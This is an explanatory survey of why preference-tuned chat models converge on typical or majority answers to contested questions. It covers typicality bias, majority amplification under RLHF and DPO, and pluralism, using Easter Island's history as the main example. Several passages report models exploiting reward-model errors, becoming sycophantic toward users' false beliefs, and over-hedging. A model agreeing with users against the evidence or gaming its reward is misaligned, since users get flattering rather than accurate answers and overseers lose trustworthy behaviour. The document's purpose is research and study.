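# Central tendency in chat models' answers to contested questions

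## Contested questions, preference tuning and three meanings of the centre

Central tendency in chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude is the pull of a model's answers toward a typical, middle or mainstream position, and the sameness of those answers when someone asks the question again. It matters most on contested questions, where informed people disagree because the evidence is sparse or conflicting, or because their values differ. Developers first train a neural network to predict text, then adapt it into an assistant, partly using judgements of which of two answers people prefer. Researchers disagree about how much this second phase contributes to central tendency, and about whether the tendency is a fault.

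### Three central answers to one question

Did the people of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) cause their own population to collapse before Europeans arrived in 1722? A chat model could give at least three answers that would count as "central".

The most familiar account of Easter Island's population collapse is the "ecocide" theory, which holds that the islanders caused it themselves. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory. It says the islanders stripped the island of its forest to support some 15,000 people, famine, war and even cannibalism followed, and the population crashed in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at only 1,500 to 3,000. The theory remains very popular despite repeated challenges. A model that reproduces the most common version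 in its training text would probably give this account, which is the mode, or most frequent value in statistical terms. A model that gives it by default is offering a central narrative, meaning a single familiar account of a disputed matter.

Another model might answer that scholars disagree, with some blaming deforestation and others the Europeans, and that there are arguments on both sides. This answer is the middle, and it is hard to fault. A model can give it without weighing evidence, since nearly the same sentence would fit any historical dispute.

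The consensus answer gives the view that most specialists hold. Here it might be that people certainly deforested the island, but that recent research gives little support to a collapse before contact. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived after the supposed crash. A severe crash leaves traces in the genomes of the survivors' descendants, so the team estimated the population's size over time and compared the result with simulated histories, including some in which only a tenth of the people survived. They rejected a severe crash in the 1600s. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the island's rock gardens, whose overuse is a vital part of the collapse story. But the literature is not unanimous. Lima, Gayo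 and colleagues (2020) titled their paper *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*. A handful of papers also cannot show what share of specialists rejects the collapse, so a person or model that states a consensus usually has to estimate it.

The division into mode, middle and consensus is this survey's own and is not standard in the literature. The mode and the consensus can be the same answer where popular writing has caught up with research, and an accurate report of the consensus sounds much like the middle where specialists are evenly split. The three conflict on Rapa Nui, where the mode is yes, recent research leans toward no, and the middle commits to neither. Finding that tuned models repeat popular accounts is therefore evidence of a pull toward the mode, but it does not show how close those models stay to expert opinion.

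### Little evidence, conflicting evidence and conflicting values

Some questions stay contested because there is too little evidence to settle them, though that evidence can still count against a particular answer. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) compared four hypotheses about how forest loss and climate affected Rapa Nui's population. With comparatively few radiocarbon dates, the study could not confidently distinguish between the four, but none of the fitted models supported a population collapse before European contact.

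Other questions have plenty of evidence, but it conflicts. The loss of the island's forest and the low European headcounts fit the collapse theory, while the genomes are evidence against it, and a historian has to decide how much weight to give each.

Conflicting values produce a different kind of dispute. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Two residents might accept the same figures on traffic, air quality and travel times and still disagree, because one cares most about quiet streets and the other about access for people who cannot walk far.

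The difference matters for judging a model's answer. Rapa Nui's population either crashed in the 1600s or did not, even if nobody ever finds out, and new evidence could show which answer is true. If the two residents agree on every fact about the streets and still disagree about what to do, no further measurement can settle their dispute. Some philosophers hold that value claims are also true or false, but they have no test that both residents would have to accept. A central answer about Rapa Nui can therefore be judged on accuracy, while one about the streets needs another standard, such as whether it fairly represents the views people hold. Many real questions mix the two kinds. The street debate, for example, also includes the factual question of whether traffic falls.

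Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, draw a related distinction between "correct" and "reasonable" answers. An answer is correct if somebody can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Because either condition is enough, a popular belief can qualify as reasonable even after the evidence has turned against it. This does little harm on questions of value, but on questions of fact it allows the most common answer (the mode) to count as reasonable because it is popular.

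### From text predictor to chat model

A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency and stopped.

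Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which was used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the model learned to imitate them.

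The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. Because of the cost, most comparisons came from only one contractor each. When the researchers checked, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different person would have made a different choice in more than a quarter of cases.

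From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A scores one point higher, the prediction rises to about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predictions.

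Preference tuning gives each answer one score for everybody, which matters when the question is contested. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if every rater were indifferent. Sorensen and colleagues object to preference-based training because it fits an "average" preference and treats the variation among people as noise.

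In the last step of InstructGPT's training, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a model that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The quantity to maximise is

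average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

where β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit the penalty with preserving variety and preventing "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers".

How much variety the penalty preserves depends on β. In theory, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, the starting model might give two answers equally often, while one scores half a point higher, which means that 62% of raters prefer it. With β at 1, the ideal tuned model gives the preferred answer 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time, even though the penalty still applies. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so the objective does not reward the model for answering differently the next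 time. The starting model has normally already had supervised fine-tuning, and the penalty cannot restore any variety lost at that stage.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula for the best solution to express the reward in terms of the tuned model. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the pairs.

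Preference tuning covers the comparisons, the reward model and the optimisation against it, and also DPO. It excludes base-model training, supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a newer stage in which a program tests whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code runs. Some methods are harder to classify. In rejection sampling, which Lambert counts as the most basic RLHF technique, a reward model picks the best of several answers and the language model then learns to imitate them. This resembles supervised fine-tuning, but the training text is selected according to preferences.

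The boundaries have blurred further since 2022. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, and DeepSeek R1, a well-documented reasoning model, finished with a stage that mixed checkable tasks and preference rewards. OLMo 3, a model with an openly documented recipe, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then training on checkable tasks. Preference judgements need not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs treated the output of a larger model as better than that of a much smaller one, and that GPT-4.1 judged another portion. Open recipes help researchers because anyone can test the model after each stage. The same study found that OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users more than doubled at the DPO stage and persisted afterwards.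 Such comparisons can tie a behaviour to a stage of training, whereas comparing a base model with a finished product mixes the effects of all the stages.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

If one central answer is not enough, a model could do better in several ways. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views within one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. On the question about streets, such an answer would set out the case for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, and keeping cars' current access.

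Steerable pluralism is the ability to present a named viewpoint faithfully on request. If a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should explain what follows from that priority and keep to it. A change in the answer's wording is not enough, since a model can respond to a group's name with a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism concerns how often a model gives each answer when many users ask the same question. If half the people in some population favour a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% prefer no change, the model should give those answers in the same proportions. Somebody has to choose the population, and there is no obvious choice for a general-purpose chat model.

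A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes variety across repeated answers from the number of perspectives within a single answer, and describes current models as favouring the second at the expense of the first. A model that gives everyone the same survey of three positions is Overton-pluralistic but has no distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related suggestion that current training methods suit Overton pluralism because long conversational answers tend to include several perspectives anyway.

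Each ideal has limits on questions of fact. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Overton pluralism risks false balance, in which a weak position gets the same space as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, but add that language models are poor at this. Doing it well would require calibration, which means that the confidence a model states matches how often its statements prove correct.

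### Early reports of hedging and repetition

Researchers noticed a tendency toward the middle as soon as preference tuning was applied to general-purpose assistants. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed the size of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and other unknowns before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers thought that outcome likely and classed the answer as over-hedging. Hedging is cautious or two-sided wording, whether or not it matches the evidence, and in this answer it did not. They suspected the cause was their instruction to contractors to reward epistemic humility, from which the reward model may have learned to reward humble-sounding wording. They chose the example to illustrate the fault and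 did not count how often it occurred.

Later in 2022, users on an online forum for alignment research described a different symptom. A tuned OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, kept producing almost the same text where an untuned GPT-3 model gave varied answers. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, the tuned model strongly favoured 97. Users called this mode collapse, and many readers blamed RLHF. OpenAI then disclosed that it had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples and had not used RLHF.

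A reply from 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, put the random-number prompts to text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF. The fixation on 97 did not recur. Across four prompts, two of them new, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the tuned models. The post suggested that this was because RLHF includes a KL penalty, which limits how far variety can fall, while ordinary fine-tuning usually does not. It also conceded that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published soon afterwards, contained a case of RLHF narrowing a model's probabilities. Commenters objected that the test measured variety one token at a time, so it could miss a model that varied its wording but ended every story at a wedding. One of them found that text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than its predecessor.

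Four requests for random numbers are weak evidence about contested questions, but the exchange did show that a model can become repetitive without reinforcement learning. Human preferences could still have contributed, because text-davinci-002 was trained on text selected using people's ratings.

### Three views and four points of dispute

One view is that preference tuning causes the central tendency. Raters prefer familiar-sounding text even when the answers are equally correct, which is called typicality bias. Tuning amplifies this preference and concentrates the model's output around the usual account. On this view, the base model could give a wider range of answers, and tuning suppressed that range.

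A rival view holds that most of what tuning removes is error and noise. On this view, the apparent loss of variety is largely a loss of rambling or false answers, and the legitimate viewpoints now appear together in one longer answer instead of being spread across many.

A third position is that an assistant consulted by millions of people should stay close to expert consensus, because its users mostly cannot check its answers and the experts are right more often than the alternatives. This is a claim about what models ought to do, so someone could hold it and still accept that preference tuning is the cause of models' closeness to consensus.

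These views disagree on four points. If raters prefer fluent answers to true ones, the pull toward the centre has little to do with accuracy, and the case against tuning is stronger. The defence of consensus is strengthened most if the central answer usually proves correct even where evidence is weak. The two-sided answer is defensible where it expresses calibrated uncertainty, but it is only a habit of phrasing where the model uses the same phrases regardless of the evidence. Finally, if a better prompt or a different way of sampling answers can recover omitted viewpoints, tuning has changed the model's default answers rather than destroyed its ability to give others.

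## The case that preference tuning pulls answers toward the typical and the majority view

In the ideal case, preference tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. Two explanations of central tendency follow from this formula. The first is that raters like familiar text, so tuning favours the account the model already gave most often. The second requires only that raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, tuning can make the model give the first answer almost every time.

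### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing of tuned models' answers to the preference data, drawing on two findings from psychology. People come to like things simply by encountering them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect), and they tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better (an effect of processing fluency). Someone comparing two accounts of Rapa Nui's history might therefore prefer the one in which the islanders destroyed their own environment, because they have heard it before.

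To look for this bias in real preference data, the researchers needed a measure of familiarity, and they took it from a base model, which gives conventional text a high probability and unusual text a low one. They wrote the reward as

r = q + α × log p

where q is the answer's true quality, p is its probability under the base model, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If α is zero, only quality counts. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

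The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality, and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. At these values, changing an answer from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical would raise its chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs, adjusted statistically for correctness, and gave lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

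This result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but α may measure more than a preference for familiar answers. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or organisation, and a clearer answer may also be more probable under the base model, in which case α partly measures quality. The test also did not single out contested questions.

A broader check in *Verbalized Sampling* covered five base models and four preference datasets. The base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not match these pairs for correctness, and a base model may assign higher probability to good answers than to bad ones. The pattern also appeared in a dataset judged by GPT-4, which suggests that replacing human raters with a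 model does not remove the bias.

Language models write many of the answers in preference datasets, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the further possibility that reward models learn to score the style of those particular models highly. Text in that style would also be probable under a related base model, so a reward model could favour typical text even if no rater did.

### How the bias sharpens a model's answers

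The step from biased ratings to a narrower model is a short piece of algebra. For a single prompt, let s(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and t(y) the probability that the tuned model does. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise the sum, over all possible answers, of

t(y) × [r(y) − β × log(t(y)/s(y))]

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. The gain from adding a little probability must therefore be the same for every answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the calculus, which gives that gain as r(y) − β × log(t(y)/s(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives

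log t(y) = log s(y) + r(y)/β + constant

and taking exponentials gives the familiar result that t(y) is proportional to s(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Zhang and colleagues then put their reward into this solution, treating the base model as the starting model, so that p and s are the same. The typicality term, α × log s, becomes s^(α/β) once it is inside the exponential. The tuned probability is therefore proportional to

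s × s^(α/β) × exp(q/β) = s^γ × exp(q/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Without a typicality bias, γ is 1, and answers of equal quality keep the proportions they had in the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for any value of β. With a typicality bias, γ is greater than 1, and the ratio of common answers to rarer ones increases.

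Suppose a base model gives three equally good accounts of a disputed event in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers. If γ is set to 3 for illustration, the calculation cubes each share, giving 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. The least common account falls from one answer in five to one in twenty.

A fairly small difference in quality could reverse this. With β at 0.1, a γ of 3 corresponds to an α of 0.2. The 20% account would become as likely as the 50% account if its quality were about 0.27 points higher, a gap at which 57% of unbiased raters would choose it. Typicality bias therefore matters most as a tiebreaker, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe it. They were thinking of tasks with many good answers, such as telling a joke. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95 times. Contested questions with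 little evidence may well have the same structure, because raters have few grounds for judging one account better than another and so choose the more familiar one.

γ is hard to estimate because the HelpSteer test used the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and the two are equal only for one-token answers. Putting the measured α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 into the formula therefore gives a misleading figure, 6.7. The odds from the test are a better guide. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being the more helpful one. With β at 0.1, the ideal tuned model raises those figures to the tenth power, which multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the more typical answer rather than its rival by about 33 to 47. If the HelpSteer estimate does reflect typicality, this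 bias is large enough to matter.

### How a small majority becomes nearly every answer

The second mechanism would operate even if raters did not favour familiar answers. Suppose that 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41, in the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing by a β of 0.1 increases the gap to about 4.1, and the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the tuned model gives A about 98% of the time.

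In general, the tuned model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a version of this result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The power is then between 10 and 100. From an even start, the ideal tuned model takes the majority's side in the following share of its answers:

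| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The same thing happens with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reward model learned those proportions exactly, and the starting model gave the four answers equally often, then with β at 0.1 the tuned model would recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. The 45% of respondents who chose another policy would almost never see theirs recommended.

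Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. Earlier researchers had often blamed such failures on the reward model, either because one score cannot represent many people's preferences or because it had too little training data. Xiao and colleagues show that the problem remains even with a perfect reward model.

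The reason is that the reward model is trained to predict people's choices, while the tuned model is trained to get a high reward. A perfect reward model would correctly predict that 60% of people choose A. But A then gets a higher reward than B every time the tuned model gives it, and the training objective doesn't require B to appear in 40% of answers. The proportions would match only if β were 1 and the starting model gave the two answers equally often. With no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough for the ideal model to give A every time.

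A lopsided starting model can also cause collapse. Suppose it gives A 99 times for every B, and 60% of raters prefer B. With the penalty weight β at 1, the tuned model still gives A in more than 98% of its answers, and with β at 0.1 it gives A in about 63%. A developer therefore has to choose between a strong penalty, which preserves the starting model's leanings, and a weak one, which exaggerates the raters' majority.

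Xiao and colleagues looked for this lopsidedness in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompt and found that the starting model often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect this is partly due to length, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. The result shows lopsidedness between particular texts, but the same model might still divide its probability fairly evenly between viewpoints.

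The two mechanisms can also work together. If raters would split evenly on quality alone, but familiarity moves the split to 55–45, the familiar answer makes up 88% of the tuned model's output when β is 0.1.

Amplifying the majority view can be useful when the disagreement is only noise. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and note that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. In that case, favouring the majority works like taking a vote, and the result is more reliable than a single rater's choice. The same can hold for a question of fact if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong and they do not all make the same mistake. But a vote does not correct a misconception that many raters share, and a difference in values is not an error. The reward gap is the same in all of these cases, so training amplifies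 the majority view equally in each.

### What the KL penalty preserves

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. This may seem odd, since the ideal model would be even less varied without one. Their objection is that the penalty does two jobs with a single setting. It can be split into two parts:

KL(t, s) = average of −log s(y) over the tuned model's answers − entropy of t

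Entropy measures how widely the tuned model spreads its probability across answers. Subtracting the penalty therefore rewards the model for variety, and also for giving answers that were probable under the starting model. A developer who lowers the penalty's weight, β, so that the model can move away from a poor starting point also lowers the reward for variety.

Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two parts separate weights. In theory, a weight of 1 on entropy would reproduce the raters' proportions if the starting model was evenly balanced. In practice, quality began to fall when they increased variety too much, and the best results came from settings between the standard penalty and full proportionality. They suggest noise in the ratings may be one reason.

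Researchers draw very different conclusions about the KL penalty from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it prevents mode collapse, because an answer with some chance of appearing in the starting model keeps some chance in the tuned one. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that, at common settings, training with the penalty is designed to produce collapse. The disagreement is largely about what counts as collapse. In the 80–20 case with β at 0.1, the minority answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, which is above zero but so low that hardly any user would see it.

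GX-Chen and colleagues also show that RLHF's target distribution is already concentrated, so an algorithm that matched it perfectly would still produce a narrow model. They therefore reject the common view that tuned models lose variety because of the direction of KL divergence that RLHF uses. KL divergence is not symmetrical, and this direction is known for concentrating on one peak of a distribution, but using the opposite direction does not reliably help. Xiao and colleagues likewise find that replacing KL with other measures from the same general family does not remove the bias from the starting model.

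*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, on planning tasks, output variety kept declining without a KL penalty. Adding one preserved some of the base model's variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

### Evidence of amplification in practice

The closest test of the amplification step comes from research on sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that light tuning makes any trait, not just sycophancy, more common if answers with the trait score higher on average than answers without it. Under heavy tuning, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

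To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added false beliefs to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

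The researchers then applied a simple form of optimisation, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and decreased on prompts where they had favoured correction. This is good evidence that optimisation pushes behaviour towards whatever the reward model favours. They did not test whether reward models favour the usual account of a contested question, so that claim still depends on the evidence for typicality bias.

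Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect of tuning depends on the starting model's uncertainty. With light tuning, the change in a trait's frequency is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. For a given difference in average reward, the change is about 25 times larger when p is 50% than when it is 99%. Tuning can therefore change a base model's answers much more on a contested question where it gives several accounts than on a question it nearly always answers the same way.

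Preference tuning does not always pull answers toward the centre, because it can also make models sycophantic. A user who defends an unpopular theory may get agreement instead of the mainstream account. The pull toward a single central narrative is probably clearest when the question gives no hint of what the user believes.

Supervised fine-tuning does not seem to inherently pull answers toward the typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more or less varied than the data they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors. This supports the view that preference tuning in particular causes the pull, although text-davinci-002 became repetitive without any reinforcement learning.

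### When training falls short of the ideal

These formulas describe the best possible solution to the training objective, which real training only approaches. Stopping early keeps the model closer to its starting point, and Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI appears to use this as one way to limit the bias. A real model might therefore be less collapsed than the formulas imply.

It could also be more collapsed. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens during training instead of at the end. Reinforcement learning mostly learns from answers that the model already gives, so each answer's update depends on its current probability as well as its reward. In their simplified model, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of answers i and j changes at the rate

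p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where p is an answer's current probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

For example, suppose a model gives one good answer 40% of the time, another equally good answer 20% of the time, and bad answers otherwise. If good answers earn 1 and bad ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.6, so each good answer scores 0.4 above average. The update is 0.16 for the more common answer and 0.08 for the other, so the gap between them widens even though their rewards are equal. The ideal solution with a KL penalty would keep the two at their original two-to-one ratio. Sinha and colleagues say that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning tasks, where training gives the largest boosts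 to correct answers that were already probable under the base model.

A neural network may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case, training with a small β tends toward solutions that score well but cover few of the possible answers. Raising β may not fully solve the problem. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the distance between the tuned and starting models in two ways. A higher β sharply reduced the distance used in the penalty, but had much less effect on the one that is sensitive to dropped answers. The tuned model mostly gave answers that the starting model would also have given, but still left out many of the starting model's other answers.

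Most of this work concerns tasks with checkable answers, such as reasoning problems or molecule design, so the size of the effect for preference tuning is uncertain. Still, the work means we can't safely expect incomplete training to leave more variety than the formulas predict.

### Which answer wins

Both mechanisms would make a model repeat the same answer, but that answer need not be moderate. Typicality bias favours the base model's most likely answer, which may be dramatic or one-sided. For questions about Rapa Nui, that answer would probably be the ecocide theory. Majority amplification favours whatever most raters preferred, and the raters may be a few dozen contractors whose majority view differs from that of the public or specialists.

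The most common account may not win, because the exponent γ applies to whole pieces of text, whereas the example with three accounts treated each account as a single answer. Suppose account A makes up 50% of a base model's answers, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and account B makes up 20%, spread evenly over 10. Each wording of A then has a probability of 0.5%, and each wording of B has 2%. With γ at 3 and equal quality, the tuned model gives B about six times as often as A, because B's phrasing is more standard. Tuning could therefore favor a well-rehearsed minority position over a common view that people express in many different ways.

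Two-sided answers need a further explanation. Typicality bias would produce them if "historians disagree" were already the most typical response in the base model's training text. Majority amplification would produce them if most raters preferred balanced answers to committed ones. That preference is plausible because InstructGPT's raters had instructions to reward epistemic humility. A reward model's own bias toward vague wording could have the same effect. If a balanced and a committed answer were equally likely before tuning, a 60–40 preference for the balanced one would make it 98% of the output with β at 0.1.

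The formulas also describe how often a model gives each answer, which is separate from how confident the answer sounds. A model that answers "historians disagree" 98 times out of 100 is just as repetitive as one that answers "the islanders destroyed themselves" as often. In the tests in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts that called for an even spread of choices, although they could describe the correct distribution when asked. Repeated answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has lost its knowledge of the alternatives. Prompts that ask for a distribution, including the method in *Verbalized Sampling*, are meant to use that knowledge.

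## The case that tuning removes errors and gathers viewpoints into one answer

A tuned model whose answers are all similar may still give better answers than its base model. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) gives the example of asking which medicine to take for a cold. Five answers from a base model included sensible advice on painkillers, a suggestion of a hot bath and rest, a warning about antibiotics, a digression on how drugs are classified, and a fragment of computer code listing doses. The chat model's answers were much alike, but a single answer covered painkillers, rest and antibiotics.

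Lake and colleagues argue that tuning generally removes poor answers and combines the good ones, so most of the apparent loss of variety does not harm the user. Tuning lowers distributional pluralism because everyone gets a similar answer, but it raises Overton pluralism because that answer contains more viewpoints.

### From "yes" or "no" to "both"

Lake and colleagues tested this on disputed topics using ConflictingQA, a dataset that Wan, Wallace and Klein built for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). It pairs controversial questions with web passages that support opposite answers. Lake and colleagues took 434 of the questions, including "Is the Gender Wage Gap a Myth?" and "Were there dinosaurs on Noah's Ark?", and collected five answers to each from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They then used GPT-4 to sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other",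 which was for answers that did not address the question.

The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat model answered "both" much more often. The chat model's five answers also agreed with one another more often, so the entropy of their stances was lower. Its answers were about eleven times as long on average, and GPT-4 rated them higher for helpfulness (4.8 out of 5, against 2.2) and factuality (4.3 against 2.3).

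The claim that little of value disappeared is based on a different dataset of 50 open-ended questions, such as "Why can parrots talk?" For each chat answer, the researchers sampled five base-model answers. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and, separately, how much of its content the chat answer covered. Base-model answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful.

This is reasonable evidence that tuning discards a lot of junk, but weaker evidence about whether it also discards legitimate viewpoints. Few of these questions are controversial in the way the ConflictingQA questions are. GPT-4 also rated the helpfulness of the whole answer, not the missing part, so if a rambling answer contained an unusual but legitimate view, the loss of that view would have counted for little. GPT-4 is also preference-tuned, so it may favor familiar text as the raters do.

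The researchers told GPT-4 to ignore factual accuracy when sorting answers, so the "both" category would include an even-handed answer about dinosaurs on the Ark, which would be false balance, along with an even-handed answer about the wage gap. The category also doesn't separate a model that weighed the two positions from one that answers "both" to every question, which is itself a form of central tendency.

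People may also hold more than two views on a question. Those who agree that the wage gap is real can disagree about whether its main cause is discrimination, childcare or choice of occupation, and a "both" answer might leave out any of these. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of Overton pluralism needs its own evidence, from checking answers against a set of viewpoints that people have put forward or validated. Lake and colleagues had no such set, so they showed that answers became more two-sided, but not how much of the real range of views they covered. A gain in Overton pluralism also doesn't make up for a loss of distributional pluralism, because millions of users could still read the same two-sided account.

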